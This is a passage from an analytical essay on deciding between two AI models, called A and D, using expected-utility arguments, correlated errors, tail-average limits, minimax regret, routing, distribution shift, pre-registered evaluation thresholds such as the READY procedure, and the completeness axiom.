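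Most replies challenge the premise that a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson himself warned in a footnote that a long series may be acceptable if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes. For example, an evaluator whose utility is the logarithm of the total score prefers A for one task but D for two. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

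Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, disagrees in the standard case where people become less averse to a given bet as they get richer. With one common utility function, a person needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven, partly because eleven losses would cost $1,100, almost everything that person has. A low total score rarely ruins a deployer in this way, so Whelan's result does less to weaken the case for D.

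In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson states a contrary theorem that is too strong. It holds that the option with the higher mean wins after enough repetitions if absolute risk aversion (the utility function's curvature divided by its slope) strictly rises or strictly falls with the total. The sum of two exponential utility functions is a counterexample. Suppose the value of an extra point falls by 10% for every ten points in one function and by 20% in the other. The sum's absolute risk aversion falls as the total rises, but both functions favour A after any number of tasks, so their sum does too.

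These counterexamples require extreme attitudes to the total. The value of an extra point would have to fall by a factor of more than 10^32 between D's worst and best possible totals over 100 tasks. A deployer who cares only about the total should therefore normally choose D. The same holds for many evaluators who don't maximize expected utility. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* argues that under rank-dependent utility, people who plan a long series of small choices as a whole should behave almost as if they were risk-neutral. With f(p) = p², A ranks higher for a single task, but D ranks higher after about ten.

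Wilkinson's strongest reply is that the choice may not recur as many times as needed. One example is a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and taking a 1% chance of curing 101. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number cured would have to face this choice more than 2,500 times before preferring the gamble, but some choices with very high stakes arise only once.

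### When results do not average out

The case for the mean depends on scores being independent across tasks, but one model used many times can repeat the same mistake. If the scores on any two tasks have correlation ρ, the variance of a total over n tasks is nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where σ² is the variance of one score. If ρ is 0.1 for D and zero for A, the standard deviation of D's total over 100 tasks rises from 287 to 948. D's chance of finishing ahead drops from 0.91 to 0.66, and more tasks can raise it only to about 0.67. D's violation ratio rises to 0.24. A faulty update could cause this kind of correlation, as could an outbreak that brings a hospital many drug-dose questions in one week.

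Insurers worry about the same thing on a larger scale. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports a reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb.

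Some harms also can't be offset by good results elsewhere. If the hospital subtracts one extra point for each point below 50 on each question, 100 questions are worth 7,200 with A and 7,000 with D. The penalty applies to each bad answer separately, so the average penalty doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows, and it becomes more certain that D will turn out worse.

Long use can be a disadvantage when losses are irreversible. Suppose that each time D scores 20, there is a 1% chance of an accident that ends the deployment. D then completes an average of 91 of 100 planned tasks, and its expected total falls to about 6,900, below A's 7,200. If 1,000 tasks are planned, D completes an average of 432, for an expected total of about 32,900 compared with A's 72,000.

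Finally, each person affected may encounter the system only once. Suppose 100 patients ask one question each, and all have the rank-dependent attitude f(p) = p². Each patient values A at 68 and D at 62.4, so they all prefer A. An administrator with the same attitude, who applies it to the hospital's total across all 100 patients, values A at about 7,160 and D at about 7,440, and so prefers D.

Samuelson explained that insuring more ships lowers each owner's risk only if there are more owners to share the losses, because an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the range of its possible losses. A hospital-wide total averages out the patients' results, but unless patients are compensated, each one bears the harm from a bad answer alone.

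### Four ways to choose between A and D

A deployer for whom the long-run argument fails needs some other way to decide. Four common ones are:

| Method | Applied to A and D | Choice | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a utility function | With 2 extra points subtracted per point below 50, A is worth 72 and D 64 | A | The deployer can say how much worse bad results are |
| Limit the tail average, then maximize the mean | With a minimum of 40 on the worst fifth of tasks, A passes with 60 and D fails with 20 | A | Someone can justify both the size of the tail and the limit |
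| Minimize the largest regret | If the extra penalty k is between 0 and 2, the most a deployer can lose by choosing wrongly is 4 with A and 8 with D | A | The deployer can give a range for k and compare losses across it |
| Route tasks | Task 1 goes to A and the rest to D, which gives scores of 60, 80, 90, 90 and 100 | Both | Someone can recognise Task 1 before a model answers it |

**Stating a utility function** is the most direct method. The deployer only needs to know whether k is above the switching point of 2/3, meaning that raising a score from 20 to 50 is worth more than 50 points on ordinary tasks. Someone who knows what a score of 20 means for a patient or customer should make that judgment.

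**Limiting the tail average** suits a deployer with a minimum standard. It resembles SHARP's admissible set, with the mean used to choose among the models that pass. If another model second-order dominates the chosen one, the two must have the same mean, because the dominating model would also pass and have at least as high a mean. But the result can depend on the size of the tail. With a minimum of 40, D fails on the worst fifth but passes on the worst two-fifths, where it averages 50. The method also rejects a model with a tail average of 39 while treating tail averages of 41 and 60 as equally acceptable.

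**Minimizing the largest regret** suits a deployer who can't settle on one value of k. The choice still depends on the range of k, since A wins only if that range extends above 4/3. It can also depend on which other models are compared. If k runs from 0 to 1.2, the largest regret is 3.2 for D and 4 for A. Adding a model that scores 74 on every task raises D's largest regret to 5.2 and leaves A's at 4, so A moves ahead of D even if the new model is too expensive to use.

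**Routing** does best in the example because the combined system first-order dominates both A and D. Unlike a small portfolio of rankings for different users, it sends each task to one model. In practice, a router makes mistakes. If it sends A a share q of Task 1 cases and wrongly sends A a share m of the other tasks, the mean is 76 + 8q − 12m, which exceeds D's mean whenever m is less than two-thirds of q. But if even one Task 1 case in a thousand reaches D, the combined system can score 20 and no longer dominates A.

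Deployers might instead use a second model to check the first, but this helps less if the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing their answers would miss those errors. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related problem for people who are turned down by one institution and try another. If both institutions rely on similar models, a second attempt protects people less than it would if the models' errors were independent, and the same people can be harmed each time. Rosanes (2026) reports a similar warning from insurance research in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks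 independent*.

### A tail average as a forecast about deployment

A tail average can also be read as a worst-case mean. If each kind of task can become at most Λ times as common in deployment as it was in the test, a model's lowest possible mean equals its average over the worst 1/Λ of its test results. The mean is lowest when the worst tasks get as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. At Λ = 2.5, each task's share can rise from 20% to 50%, so D's worst mix is half Task 1 and half Task 2. Its mean on that mix is 50, the same as its average over the worst two-fifths.

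| Λ | A task's share can rise from 20% to | A's lowest mean | D's lowest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 72 | 76 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 70 | 70 |
| 1.67 | 33% | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 65 | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | 60 | 20 |

Two people with the same attitude to risk can therefore disagree about A and D because they differ on how the question mix might shift in deployment. Someone who thinks the test mix will hold takes D, while someone who wants protection in case drug-dose questions become twice as common takes A. In these terms, second-order dominance means that the better model has at least as high a worst-case mean for every Λ. A is safer than C in this sense however far the mix shifts.

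*The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) applies this long-known equivalence to investment strategies. It argues that ranking by past averages is correct only if Λ = 1, and that past data can't reveal Λ because Λ concerns the future. The first claim is about guaranteeing the right ranking in every possible comparison. In a particular comparison, the mean can still be right when Λ is larger, as it is for A and D up to Λ = 1.25. The second claim matters more to deployers. Logs can show how the mix of tasks has changed, which makes some values of Λ more plausible than others, but somebody still has to decide how much further the mix might change.

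This interpretation doesn't explain all caution, because a patient who knows the exact mix of questions may still dislike a one-in-five chance of a very bad answer. Reweighting also covers only the kinds of task in the test, so a new kind of task that both models fail could lower their means further than any Λ allows.

### Fixing the limit in advance

A deployer who uses a tail limit can fix it before seeing the results, so that nobody adjusts it to favour a preferred model. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a procedure of this kind from the company Scale AI. READY assesses an AI agent together with a rule for when a human should check its work. It has three stages:

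1. Run the agent on representative cases and record which ones succeed.
2. Use some of the cases to find the cheapest checking rule that meets a reliability target.
3. Freeze the rule, and approve it only if results on the remaining cases show, with a stated level of confidence, that it meets the target.

Reliability counts every failure equally, so READY also allows a limit on the tail average, the mean loss across the worst cases. Before looking at the held-out results, the evaluator must specify how to measure a loss, what share of cases counts as the tail, the limit and the confidence level. The upper confidence bound on the tail average must fall within the limit. If there are too few bad cases for a precise bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the evaluator may not relax the limit. With the 375 held-out cases in Chatrath and colleagues' main example, the worst 5% is about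 19 cases and the worst 1% is about four.

That example covers 16 agent systems that answer questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors. These figures assume that reviewers get 90% of cases right. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only by sending every case to a human, so a system can meet this kind of target without handling any cases alone.

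Setting a limit in advance prevents one kind of manipulation, but it doesn't show that the limit or the size of the tail is right. READY makes the tail limit optional and leaves its level to whoever defines the work. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a single level is unlikely to suit all applications and users. They train one model whose caution users can adjust, but each user still has to choose a setting.

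Using a sample of data to choose a model can also add risk. In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) show that averaging the tail risks of the possible choices can understate the risk of the whole procedure. Suppose one model always loses 5 points and another loses 50 points on 1% of tasks and nothing otherwise. Both lose an average of 5 points over the worst 10% of tasks. If a hospital chain tests the models separately at each site and by chance half the sites choose each one, the chain's average loss over its worst 10% of tasks is 7.25 points. Either model would meet a limit of 6 points at every site, but the chain as a whole would exceed it.

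### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

The completeness axiom of standard decision theory requires a person to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. If rationality requires this, a deployer who can't rank A and D has made a mistake or hasn't thought long enough. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should. He showed that someone who satisfies the other axioms can still have a utility function that agrees with all their strict preferences. But that function may also rank pairs the person leaves unranked, so it can't be used to identify those pairs.

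In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to represent a person's incomplete ranking by a set of utility functions. The person ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. Dominance has the same form, so the mathematics is the same for one undecided person and for a group whose members have each decided differently.

For a published comparison or a hospital committee, it is natural to interpret the incomplete ranking as a group's. Each member may have a complete ranking, so the lack of a group ranking between A and D doesn't mean that anyone has reasoned badly.

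The main argument for completeness is that a single person who can't rank some options might make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Suppose a vendor improves A by one point on every task. A deployer has the improved version and can't rank either version against D. The deployer might agree to exchange the improved A for D, and later exchange D for the original A. Each exchange seems permissible, but the deployer ends up with a model that scores one point lower on every task.

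The deployer can avoid the loss by refusing any exchange that would leave them with a model worse than one they have already given up. However, the choice between D and A then depends on what the deployer had before, which some philosophers consider irrational. An organization can follow this rule if it keeps a record of the models it has rejected. It can also choose a k or a tail limit before the first exchange and keep to it, so that its policy is consistent even if nobody believes the chosen model is better for everyone.
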